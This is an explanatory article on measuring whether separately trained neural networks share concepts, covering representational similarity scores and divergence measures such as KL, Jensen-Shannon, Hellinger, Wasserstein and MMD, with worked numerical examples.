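# Measuring agreement between concepts learned by different neural networks with divergence metrics

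## What would it mean for two networks to share a concept?

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Given a photograph of a cat, the first layer of an image classifier computes perhaps a few hundred numbers from the pixels, the next layer computes new numbers from those, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label. Each number is computed by a neuron and is called that neuron's activation. A layer's representation of an input is the list of activations it computes for that input. Training adjusts the weights, which set how strongly each neuron affects the neurons in the next layer, until the final scores are correct. It does not directly constrain what the neurons in the intermediate layers respond to.

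Two networks trained separately on the same task tend to have different internal values, even where their answers agree. Researchers compare these values to find out whether a second training run reaches the same solution, or whether an image model and a text model have learned the same categories. Divergence measures are one family of tools for this. They take a probability distribution from each network and return a number that is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. Whether a small divergence shows that the networks share concepts, and whether sharing concepts implies that a map exists from one network's concepts to the other's, depends on what "sharing a concept" means. The phrase has at least four different meanings.

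### Concepts, clusters and features

There is no agreed mathematics of concepts. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) compared ten formal frameworks, including geometry, probability, logic and graphs, and found that none naturally supports everything people and machines do with concepts. For comparing networks, it is enough to define a concept as a pattern in a representation that picks out a class or property of inputs. Individual studies narrow this definition differently.

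The pattern may be a concept cluster, a group of inputs that the network represents similarly. For example, a hundred cat photographs form a cluster if their representations are closer to each other than to those of other photographs. Membership can be all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. The pattern may also be a feature, a single direction in activation space. The further a representation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

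Sometimes a single neuron represents a concept, but often the concept is a direction across many neurons. To find such directions, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and writes each representation as a sum of a few of them, $x \approx c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + \dots$, with nearly all the coefficients $c$ at zero. The SAE is trained to reduce the squared error of this reconstruction. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a dictionary entry most and give it a name, such as "whiskers". *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) notes that SAEs have become the default way to extract concepts.

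### The coordinate problem

Suppose a layer of two neurons has activations (2, 1) for a photograph of a cat, and the next layer computes a "cat" score by weighting them 3 and 1. The score is 3·2 + 1·1 = 7. If we swap the two neurons along with their weights, the activations become (1, 2), the weights become (1, 3), and the score is still 7. If we instead rotate the original activations and weights by a quarter turn, they become (−1, 2) and (−1, 3), and the score is 1 + 6 = 7. All three versions produce the same score as each other for every input, but the first neuron's activation for this photograph is 2, 1 or −1 depending on the version. Comparing only the first neurons would therefore wrongly suggest that the versions had learned different concepts of a cat.

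Swapping works in any layer. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the recipe: reorder the rows of the weight matrix that feeds the layer, reorder the neurons' constant terms with them, and reorder the columns of the next weight matrix to match. A layer of $M$ neurons has $M!$ such orderings, which for ten neurons is already 3,628,800. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, put the general case in one line. If $X$ holds a layer's activations and $W$ the next layer's weights, then for any invertible matrix $A$

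$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW,$$

so the next layer receives exactly what it received before.

Most networks pass each neuron's sum through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A rotation before this step generally changes the result, but the next layer can undo a rotation after it. The next layer can also undo reordering the neurons or multiplying a ReLU neuron by a positive number, whether the change comes before or after the nonlinear function.

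Two layers may also differ in width. Copying a neuron and splitting its outgoing weights between the two copies adds a neuron without changing the function the network computes. The extra neuron has no counterpart in the original layer.

### Comparing responses to a shared probe set

Researchers usually show both networks the same inputs, called the probe set, and compare how they respond. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) defines a layer's representation as a table with one row per input in the probe set and one column per neuron. If the inputs are photographs, row 17 represents the same photograph in both networks' tables, so the rows correspond even though the columns do not. One can therefore compare which photographs lie close together in each network. Reordering the neurons or rotating their axes does not change the result,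 and the comparison works for layers of any width.

The table can also be read by columns, with each neuron as the vector of its responses over the whole probe set and a layer as the space these vectors span. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two small networks on a toy regression task from different random starting weights. The networks' most active neurons looked quite different, but after the researchers aligned the two spaces with linear maps, the leading directions were nearly identical except for a flip of sign.

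Comparing networks by distances was partly a response to a philosophical objection. Paul Churchland had argued that nearness in a network's activation space captures similarity of meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that two positions are comparable only within the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are. Networks with different units and weights have different dimensions, so on Churchland's view nobody could say whether they mean the same. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) argued that networks can be compared by whether their points stand at the same distances from one another, even if their dimensions differ. For $m$ inputs, they computed the $m(m-1)/2$ distances between pairs in each network and correlated the two lists. They developed the argument in a journal article in 2000.

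Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 spectral readings into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, and encoded the readings in four different ways to imitate species with different sense organs. Networks trained on the same encoding from different starting weights correlated above 0.87. Across the three encodings that kept the spectral values, the correlations were above 0.8. In a second experiment with three to ten neurons in the middle layer, networks of different widths but the same encoding averaged about 0.93. However, networks in that experiment that received only a serial number for each reading correlated at about 0.3 with networks that received the spectrum. They had learned the same five labels but arranged the inputs quite differently. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely cause.

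Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, did not accept this answer. They wrote that the dimensions of a neural space are neurons while those of a semantic space are properties, and that similarity in one does not establish similarity in the other. Suppose my concept of a rock involves only hardness, colour and weight. Yours agrees on all of these, but you also hold that rocks are more animate than turtles. Do we have similar concepts of a rock? Their argument is about meaning, which no correlation of distances can settle. But it also matters in practice, because the score cannot reflect our disagreement about rocks if nothing in the probe set varies in animacy. The problem also arises in neuroscience, where Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrong inferences about mechanism could explain contradictory findings on how closely deep networks resemble primate vision.

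### Four kinds of agreement

Sharing a concept could mean that two networks group the probe inputs alike, that their features match one to one, that one network's representation can be computed from the other's (a translation), or that their outputs agree. Four photographs, of a cat, a dog, a car and a truck, are enough to distinguish these criteria. In network A below, the first neuron is positive for animals and negative for vehicles, and the second is positive for the smaller of each pair (cat, car) and negative for the larger (dog, truck).

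| Network | Activations for cat, dog, car, truck | Groups as in A? | Neurons match A's? | A's layer recoverable? | Labels as in A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | – | – | – | – |
| B: A rotated by 45° | (0.7, 2.1), (2.1, 0.7), (−2.1, −0.7), (−0.7, −2.1) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| C: first neuron only | 2, 2, −2, −2 | yes | one of two | no | only animal or vehicle |
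| D: second neuron × 5 | (2, 5), (2, −5), (−2, 5), (−2, −5) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| E: A with two labels exchanged | as in A | yes | yes | yes | no |

B preserves all the distances in A, and rotating it back recovers A exactly. Neither of B's neurons tracks size by itself, but size is still present as a diagonal direction across both. Whether B's features match A's therefore depends on whether the feature extraction method finds that direction. This is a current problem with SAEs. Dhimoila and colleagues found that good translation and one-to-one correspondence between concepts did not reliably produce each other.

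Network D reverses the pattern. Its neurons carry A's two features, and dividing the second by five recovers A. But the cat is now 4 units from the car and 10 from the dog, so the clusters are small things and large things instead of animals and vehicles. Network C shows that translation may work in only one direction. We can compute C from A but not A from C, because the cat and the dog have the same activation in C. Network E has the same layer as A, but its final layer labels cats as dogs.

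Comparing activations measures representational similarity, and comparing outputs measures functional similarity. Klabunde and colleagues stress that neither implies the other. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the relationship between the two exactly for linear networks with two layers of weights. Replacing the weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible $Q$, changes the hidden representation but not the output. Such networks have enough freedom that Braun and colleagues could take one that sorts items into a hierarchy and arrange its hidden representations of the items in the shape of an elephant, without hurting its performance on the task.

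*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It shows that a broad class of weight changes that preserve the function affects the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons. Network D is an example of rescaling. Added neurons can distort the comparison more, because a neuron that the next layer ignores still counts in every distance. On XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on, the paper gives examples of networks that compute the same function with nearly uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs, and others that compute different functions with highly correlated tables.

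These constructions show what can happen but give little evidence about how often training produces it. Both papers identify conditions that limit this freedom. In the linear case, choosing the smallest total weights completely determines the similarities between inputs, and a network that must tolerate noise in its weights can depart only slightly from the structure of the task. Requiring tolerance of noise in the inputs does not impose such a limit.

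### Three scores for a whole layer

Most published comparisons summarize the similarity of two layers as one number. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of neurons in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the probe set. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many pairs as the smaller layer has dimensions. The score is the average correlation, or the average of its square. Any invertible linear transformation of a layer, such as rotating, stretching or mixing its neurons, leaves the score unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues proved that CCA therefore cannot distinguish one full-rank representation from another when a layer has at least as many neurons as the probe set has inputs. SVCCA, introduced by Raghu and colleagues, reduces the influence of noise by first discarding the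 directions in which activations barely vary.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from similarities between inputs. After subtracting each neuron's mean, it takes the dot product of every pair of inputs within each network and measures how well the two resulting tables line up. In its linear form, for activation tables $X$ and $Y$,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

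where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA ignores reordering, rotation, reflection and a common change of scale. It does react to the stretching of one direction relative to another. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this, because the directions of largest variance tend to be similar across trained networks and a score that disregards scale throws that information away.

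Nearest-neighbour overlap is more local. The measure takes the $k$ other inputs closest to each probe input in each network, computes the share that the two lists have in common, and averages over inputs. A score of 1 means that every input has identical neighbours in both networks, and 0 means that none are shared, but *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score also rises to 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the whole collection. Reordering, rotation and uniform scaling don't change the overlap. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also stays the same under any change of distances that preserves their order, even a nonlinear one that lowers CKA.

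For the four photographs, with one neighbour each, the scores come out as follows.

| Compared with A | CCA | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (rotated) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (size missing) | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| D (size stretched) | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |

C has lost one of A's two concepts, size, but still scores almost perfectly. CCA averages only over the dimensions of the smaller layer, CKA gives size little weight because it accounts for little of A's variance, and the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog whether or not size is represented. D has kept both concepts, yet its scores range from 0 to 1. Intermediate values are also hard to interpret. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that networks are converging on a common representation, reports a neighbour overlap that rises only to 0.16, and the paper leaves open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

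A single similarity score for a layer doesn't show which concepts two networks share, so some researchers score each concept separately. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses regression on one network's activations to predict how strongly each of the other network's concepts is present in an image, and reports a correlation for each concept. Predicting A's concepts from C's activations this way would succeed perfectly for "animal" and fail for "small".

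## What do divergence measures tell us about two distributions?

To compare networks one concept at a time, researchers can write each concept's responses as a probability distribution. Suppose network A has a "cat" feature, and 70% of its total activation over a set of photographs falls on cats, 20% on dogs, 5% on cars and 5% on trucks. The shares sum to 1, so they form a distribution, P = (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05). Network B has three features that might be the same concept:

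- a near match, (0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.05), which responds a little more to dogs
- a vehicle feature, (0.05, 0.05, 0.50, 0.40)
- an animals-only feature, (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0)

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the best-known divergence in 1951. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous variables. With the near match as $Q$, cats contribute 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.60) = 0.108 and dogs contribute 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.081. Cars and trucks contribute nothing because their shares are equal. The total is 0.027. For the vehicle feature it is 1.91.

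### The cost of using the wrong code

The formula comes from data compression. Suppose we draw categories at random with probabilities P and record a long list of them in 0s and 1s. Common categories should get short codewords. The ideal length for a category of probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives one bit and 1/8 gives three. These lengths need not be whole numbers, because encoding the categories in long blocks can bring the average length as close as we like to the ideal. The ideal average length, $\sum p_i\log_2(1/p_i)$, is the entropy of P, which is 1.2568 bits per photograph here.

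Now suppose we build the code for $Q$ while the photographs still arrive with probabilities P. The average length becomes $\sum p_i\log_2(1/q_i)$, and the excess over the best possible code is

$$\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{1}{q_i}-\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is the KL divergence. A code built for the near match uses 0.22 bits too many for each cat and 0.58 too few for each dog. Cats are more common, so the average rises to 1.2955 bits, a waste of 0.0387. dit's *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a documentation page for a Python library, gives an even simpler case: describing a coin that lands on one side three times in four with a code for a fair coin wastes 0.1887 bits per toss.

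The waste of 0.0387 bits is the same quantity as the earlier figure of 0.027, which is in nats. Base-2 logarithms give bits and natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The figures below are in nats.

KL is also the average evidence that a draw from $P$ gives for $P$ over $Q$, where the evidence from outcome $i$ is $\log(p_i/q_i)$. A hundred draws from $P$ give an average of 2.7 nats of evidence against the near match, or odds of about 15 to 1. Two or three draws are usually enough to give evidence that strong against the vehicle feature.

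### What a KL score guarantees

KL is never negative, even though single terms can be. Since $\ln t\le t-1$ for every positive $t$,

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}\le\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}-1\right)\le 0,$$

and equality holds only if the distributions are the same. A small KL also limits how far they can differ. Pinsker's inequality, which Cai and Lim (2020), in *Distances between probability distributions of different dimensions*, extend to spaces of unequal dimension, implies that no event's probability can differ between $P$ and $Q$ by more than $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. For the near match the limit is 0.116, and the largest actual difference is 0.10. For the vehicle feature the limit is 0.98, which rules out almost nothing.

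KL has no upper limit. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, give the usual conventions that an outcome $P$ never produces contributes zero, and one that $P$ produces but $Q$ never does contributes infinity. KL is therefore infinite with the animals-only feature as $Q$. In the other direction, averaging under the animals-only feature, it is only 0.108. A single car proves that the draws did not come from the animals-only feature, but no number of cats and dogs can prove that they did not come from $P$. A comment on *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* gives a continuous version, in which one distribution has two peaks and another covers just one of them. The one-peaked distribution is a bad model of the two-peaked one because it misses a whole class of events, while the two-peaked distribution is a tolerable model of the one-peaked one.

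Zeros are common because a sparse autoencoder sets nearly all its coefficients to zero on any given input. The usual fix is to replace each zero with a small number and rescale, but the result depends on the number chosen. For the animals-only feature, replacing the two zeros with 0.001 reduces its KL divergence from P from infinity to 0.30, while replacing them with 0.000001 reduces it to 0.99.

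KL divergence is additive over independent variables. If both distributions treat a hundred features as independent, and each feature contributes 0.027 nats, the total is 2.7 nats. A total for many features therefore can't be compared directly with a score for one. A total of 2.7 nats over a hundred features is much closer agreement than 1.91 nats over a single feature.

KL also doesn't change if we apply the same invertible map to the outcomes of both distributions, such as renaming the categories or converting both sets of measurements from metres to feet. This doesn't solve the coordinate problem, because two separately trained networks have in effect had different maps applied to them.

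### The dispute over symmetry

The two directions of KL are 0.027 and 0.029 for the near match, but they can be as far apart as 0.108 and infinity. *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* lists this asymmetry among the properties that seem confusing at first. *Why is Kullback-Leibler divergence not a distance?* (2017) calls it a feature, not a bug. Some people go further and say that wanting a symmetric KL is a sign of having picked the wrong tool. In their view, KL measures the loss from modelling a true distribution with a false one, so the average must be taken under the true one.

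This is a good argument for keeping KL asymmetric, and also a reason to use a different measure for most comparisons between networks. Neither A's distribution nor B's is the true one, so there is usually no reason to average under A rather than B. An asymmetric measure makes sense if we want to know whether B's feature could replace A's in a particular use. An infinite score for the animals-only feature is then appropriate, because A's feature sometimes responds to vehicles and B's never does.

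The simplest symmetric alternative adds the two directions. This is Jeffreys' divergence, one of the measures in *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015). It gives 0.056 for the near match but is still infinite for the animals-only feature. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with their average, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

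For P and the animals-only feature, $M$ is (0.725, 0.225, 0.025, 0.025). The two KL terms are 0.021 and 0.052, so JS is 0.036. $M$ is at least half of each distribution everywhere, so no ratio $p_i/m_i$ exceeds 2. JS is therefore always finite and at most ln 2, about 0.693.

If we flip a fair coin to choose $P$ or $Q$ and then draw one outcome from the chosen distribution, JS is the average amount of information the outcome gives about the coin flip. This is at most ln 2 nats, the entropy of a fair coin flip. The square root of JS is a metric because it is symmetric, is zero only for equal distributions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two distributions is never more than the distance by way of a third. KL lacks this property, which is partly why a theorem about shared latents holds for JS but failed for KL.

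The Hellinger distance is another bounded metric:

$$D_{\mathrm{H}}(P,Q)=\Big(1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

In this form, the Hellinger distance ranges from 0 to 1. Gibbs and Su warn that some texts omit a factor, which raises the maximum to $\sqrt2$, and that others use the name for the squared distance, so published values may not be comparable.

KL, JS and the squared Hellinger distance are all f-divergences, which depend only on the ratios $p_i/q_i$ and on how much weight each ratio gets. The choice among the three matters when the distributions are far apart or contain zeros, but it barely matters when they are close, because JS and the squared Hellinger distance both approach a quarter of KL. For the near match, both are 0.007.

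### Taking similarity between categories into account

No f-divergence depends on how similar the categories are. If we swap the probabilities of dog and car in both distributions, A's feature becomes (0.70, 0.05, 0.20, 0.05) and the near match becomes (0.60, 0.05, 0.30, 0.05). The features now differ on cars instead of dogs, but KL is still 0.027. Similarly, if one feature responds only to cats and another only to dogs, KL is infinite, JS is ln 2 and the Hellinger distance is 1. All three values stay the same if the second feature responds only to trucks instead.

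The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, depends on the distances between outcomes. If we treat P as piles of sand, it is the least work needed to rearrange them into $Q$, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,d(i,j).$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount moved from outcome $i$ to outcome $j$, and the amounts must use up $P$ and add up to $Q$. In network A's layer, the cat is 2 units from the dog and 4 from the car. Turning $P$ into the near match moves 0.10 from cat to dog, for a distance of 0.20. Turning it into the exchanged version moves the same 0.10 from cat to car, for a distance of 0.40. Cai and Lim point out that the Wasserstein distance can also stay finite where an f-divergence does not.

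The drawback is that someone has to choose the distances. In network D, where the cat is 10 units from the dog and 4 from the car, the disagreement about dogs scores 1.0 and the one about cars 0.40, so the order reverses. Gibbs and Su define KL and the Hellinger distance on any set of outcomes to which we can assign probabilities, but the Wasserstein distance only on sets that also have a metric. If that metric comes from one of the two networks, the score already depends on which outcomes that network places close together.

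Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes a kernel instead, a function $k(x,y)$ that says how similar two outcomes are. It compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x,x'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $y,y'$ from $Q$. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance $d$ grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$.

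The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes that MMD is a metric when the kernel is "characteristic", as the Gaussian kernel is, but that the linear kernel, a dot product, is not characteristic. With a linear kernel, MMD compares only the means. In A's layer, a distribution split equally between the cat at (2, 1) and the truck at (−2, −1) has its mean at (0, 0), and so does one split equally between the dog and the car. The linear kernel therefore gives an MMD of zero for these two distributions, although they have no photograph in common, while a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma=2$ gives 0.58. With a very small bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel treats different photographs as unrelated, so MMD ignores how similar they are. With a very large bandwidth, the kernel treats all photographs as nearly identical, so MMD approaches zero.

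The table compares P with each of B's three features. The last two columns use distances in A's layer, with $\sigma=2$ for MMD.

| Feature in B | KL, average under P | KL, average under B's feature | JS | Hellinger | Wasserstein | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near match | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Animals-only | ∞ | 0.108 | 0.036 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Vehicle | 1.91 | 1.78 | 0.376 | 0.64 | 3.29 | 0.97 |

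Every measure ranks the near match first, but they disagree about which feature is the worst match. KL averaged under P ranks the animals-only feature last, below a feature that responds mainly to cars and trucks, while all the others rank the vehicle feature last. A researcher could therefore use any of them here to find the feature of B most like "cat", but the full ranking of candidates depends on which measure they choose.

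In *VERaiPHY*, a statistical guide for physicists who use machine learning, Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single measure is best for every task. They find KL convenient when the probabilities are available, and prefer the Wasserstein distance when the distance between samples matters. MMD is practical because a simple formula estimates its square from samples, without first estimating either distribution. The estimate gets noisier as the number of dimensions grows, so they recommend MMD for low to moderate dimensions. All of these measures can mislead when samples are small.

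### KL between Gaussians

For continuous values, KL usually requires an estimate of two densities, which is hard in a layer with hundreds of neurons. One shortcut is to fit a Gaussian to each set of values. For one variable with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal N_1\,\|\,\mathcal N_2)=\ln\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}+\frac{\sigma_1^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}-\frac12.$$

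Suppose two networks estimate the weights of cats from photographs, and each network's estimates are normally distributed. The first network's estimates have a mean of 4 kg and a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the second's have a mean of 5 kg and a standard deviation of 2 kg. The KL divergence is 0.44 when we average under the first distribution and 1.31 when we average under the second. The second value is larger because the narrow distribution is a poor model of the wide one, since it assigns almost no probability to the wide one's extreme values.

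For $n$ variables with mean vectors $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac12\Big[\ln\frac{|\Sigma_2|}{|\Sigma_1|}+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_2^{-1}\Sigma_1)-n+(\mu_2-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma_2^{-1}(\mu_2-\mu_1)\Big].$$

The formula uses only means and covariances, so two layers with very different clusters can score zero if their means and covariances match. It also requires invertible covariance matrices, so it fails when they are estimated from no more photographs than there are neurons.

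KL can violate the triangle inequality, even for Gaussians. If three networks' estimates have means of 4, 5 and 6 kg and standard deviations of 1 kg, KL is 0.5 between the first and second and 0.5 between the second and third, but 2 between the first and third. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, found the exact maximum for the divergence between the first and third Gaussians, given the other two divergences $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. When these are small, the maximum is about $(\sqrt{\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_2})^2$, which is four times either one if they are equal. The factor grows for larger divergences, so that when both are 0.5, the third can reach 3.3. Someone who finds that network A agrees with B and B with C should therefore still compare A with C.

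### A divergence needs a common set of outcomes

KL stays at 0.44 if we convert both networks' estimates from kilograms to grams. If we convert only the second network's, KL rises to 10.2, even though the estimates themselves haven't changed. The formula compares the probability of "4" under each distribution, which only makes sense if "4" is the same outcome in both.

Raw activations have this problem in every neuron, with no known conversion. Network B's layer, for example, is A's rotated by 45°. If we treat their neurons as the same two axes and fit a Gaussian to each network's activations for the four photographs, KL is 0.56. A rotation of 180° gives zero, but only because it moves the cat to where A has the truck and the dog to where A has the car. Neither number measures whether the networks' concepts agree. When the layers have different widths, we cannot write the formula at all.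 KL, JS, Hellinger, Wasserstein and MMD all compare distributions over a single set of outcomes, so none is defined between the raw activation spaces of two networks until somebody chooses a common space.

Cai and Lim propose a way to compare distributions on spaces of different dimensions. They project the higher-dimensional distribution onto the lower-dimensional space by rotating it, dropping dimensions and shifting it, and take the smallest divergence that any such projection achieves. They prove that embedding the lower-dimensional distribution in the larger space instead always gives the same answer. The only alternative they knew of was the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which matches up the distances within each space but tends to be very hard to compute.

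Cai and Lim's distance is too loose for comparing concepts because it is zero whenever one distribution is a projected, rotated or shifted copy of the other. Network C has only A's first neuron and has lost the concept of size, but its distance from A is zero because it is an exact projection of A. The distance also ignores which photograph produced which point, so a match that pairs A's point for a cat with another network's point for a truck would still count.

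The "cat" example avoids these problems because its outcomes are kinds of photograph, so "dog" is the same outcome in P as in B's distributions, however each network arranges its neurons. But the result still depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) notes that merging outcomes never increases an f-divergence. If we merge cats with dogs and cars with trucks, P and the near match both become (0.90, 0.10), and their KL drops from 0.027 to zero. Dividing the outcomes more finely can raise the KL. A feature that responds only to tabby cats and one that responds only to black cats have a KL of zero when the outcome is "cat", but an infinite KL when each photograph is a separate outcome.

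## How can a network's concepts be written as comparable distributions?

The "cat" feature was a distribution over kinds of photograph. Researchers have also defined distributions over single photographs, the neurons of a layer, the possible values of a concept, and the cells of a map of activation space. Others compare whole tables of similarities between inputs. This choice determines what a small divergence means and whether it can be computed between two networks or only within one.

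### Distributions over shared inputs

Suppose we show two networks the same 100 photographs. The softmax function turns one neuron's responses $a_1,\dots,a_{100}$ into a distribution over the photographs:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

Applying softmax to each neuron's activations across the same set of photographs gives every neuron in both networks a probability distribution over those photographs, so we can compute the KL divergence between any two neurons. The divergence is low when the two neurons assign similar probabilities to each photograph, and high when one responds strongly to photographs that barely activate the other. Softmax also works when some activations are negative, whereas dividing each activation by the total can then give negative probabilities.

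In *Composing Novel Classes*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2024) used this method to study category discovery, the task of sorting unlabelled images when only some of the classes have labelled examples. They defined a concept as the input that most activates a given neuron. Their baseline added a linear layer to an encoder trained only on the labelled classes. On new types of car, it was 52.8% accurate, compared with 49.3% and 44.3% for two earlier methods, SPTNet and crNCD. They suspected that the earlier methods had missed some useful concepts. Using 100 random photographs of cars, they computed the KL divergence from each of the 768 neurons in the baseline's encoder to every neuron in an earlier method's encoder, and kept the smallest value for each baseline neuron.

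| Smallest KL | Neurons, against SPTNet | Neurons, against crNCD |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.01–0.1 | 264 | 113 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 181 | 141 |
| 0.2–0.5 | 190 | 289 |
| 0.5–1.0 | 77 | 192 |
| Above 1.0 | 43 | 26 |

They described the 43 neurons above 1.0 as entirely distinct from SPTNet's and the next 77 as different. They concluded that the baseline had concepts the other methods lacked.

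These thresholds depend on the size of the activations. Suppose one neuron responds to a cat, a dog, a car and a truck with (2, 1, 0, 0), and a neuron in another network responds with (0, 0, 2, 1). The KL between their softmax distributions is 1.20. If we divide all the activations by ten, both distributions become nearly uniform and the KL drops to 0.013, although one neuron still responds more strongly to animals and the other to vehicles. The KL from the first neuron to a copy of itself with doubled activations is 0.22. Rescaling like this need not change what the network computes. Dividing each neuron's responses by their standard deviation before applying softmax would remove the dependence on scale.

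Taking the smallest of many values also lowers the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the highest of many similarity scores tends to be high even between unrelated representations, and that it tends to rise with the number of comparisons. Suppose 1% of unrelated neurons have a KL below 0.5 from a given neuron by chance. With 768 independent candidates, the probability that none has a KL below 0.5 is $0.99^{768}$, or about 1 in 2,250.

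The low values in the table are therefore weak evidence of shared concepts. The high values are better evidence of a difference, because 43 neurons scored above 1.0 even though each was compared with 768 candidates. But they show only that no single neuron in SPTNet responds like those 43. SPTNet could still represent the same concepts as directions across several neurons, as network B does with size. The search also started only from the baseline's neurons, so it could not find concepts that SPTNet had and the baseline lacked.

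### Distributions over neurons

We can also fix the concept and ask how its activation is spread over a layer's neurons. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, did this for two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, using the layer just before the final classifier. That layer has 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50 and 1,280 in MobileNetV2. For each concept $c$, they averaged the activations for 100 images and divided by the total, which gives what they call a blueprint:

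$$Q_c(k)=\frac{\bar z_c(k)}{\sum_j \bar z_c(j)},$$

where $\bar z_c(k)$ is neuron $k$'s average activation. They normalized each test image in the same way to get $P_x$ and computed $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_x\,\|\,Q_c)$, adding $10^{-8}$ to $Q_c$ to avoid dividing by zero. A low value means that the image activates the neurons in the concept's typical proportions. To compare two concepts, they averaged the KL between their blueprints over both directions.

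An average can hide differences between images. Suppose every image of one concept activates two neurons equally, while half the images of another concept activate only the first neuron and half only the second. Both blueprints are (0.5, 0.5), so the KL between them is zero. The concepts still differ in the KL from each image to the blueprint, which is zero for every image of the first concept and ln 2 (about 0.69) for every image of the second.

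The two networks have no neurons in common, so this KL can only compare concepts within one network. Ponde and colleagues instead compared the networks indirectly, by checking whether pairs of concepts had the same similarity ranking in both. In each network, the blueprints for cats and dogs were the most similar, followed by dogs and cars, then cats and cars. This resembles Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of distances, but uses concepts instead of inputs. Three pairs have only six possible orderings, so two unrelated networks would agree one time in six. Ten concepts would give 45 pairs, and matching orders would be much stronger evidence.

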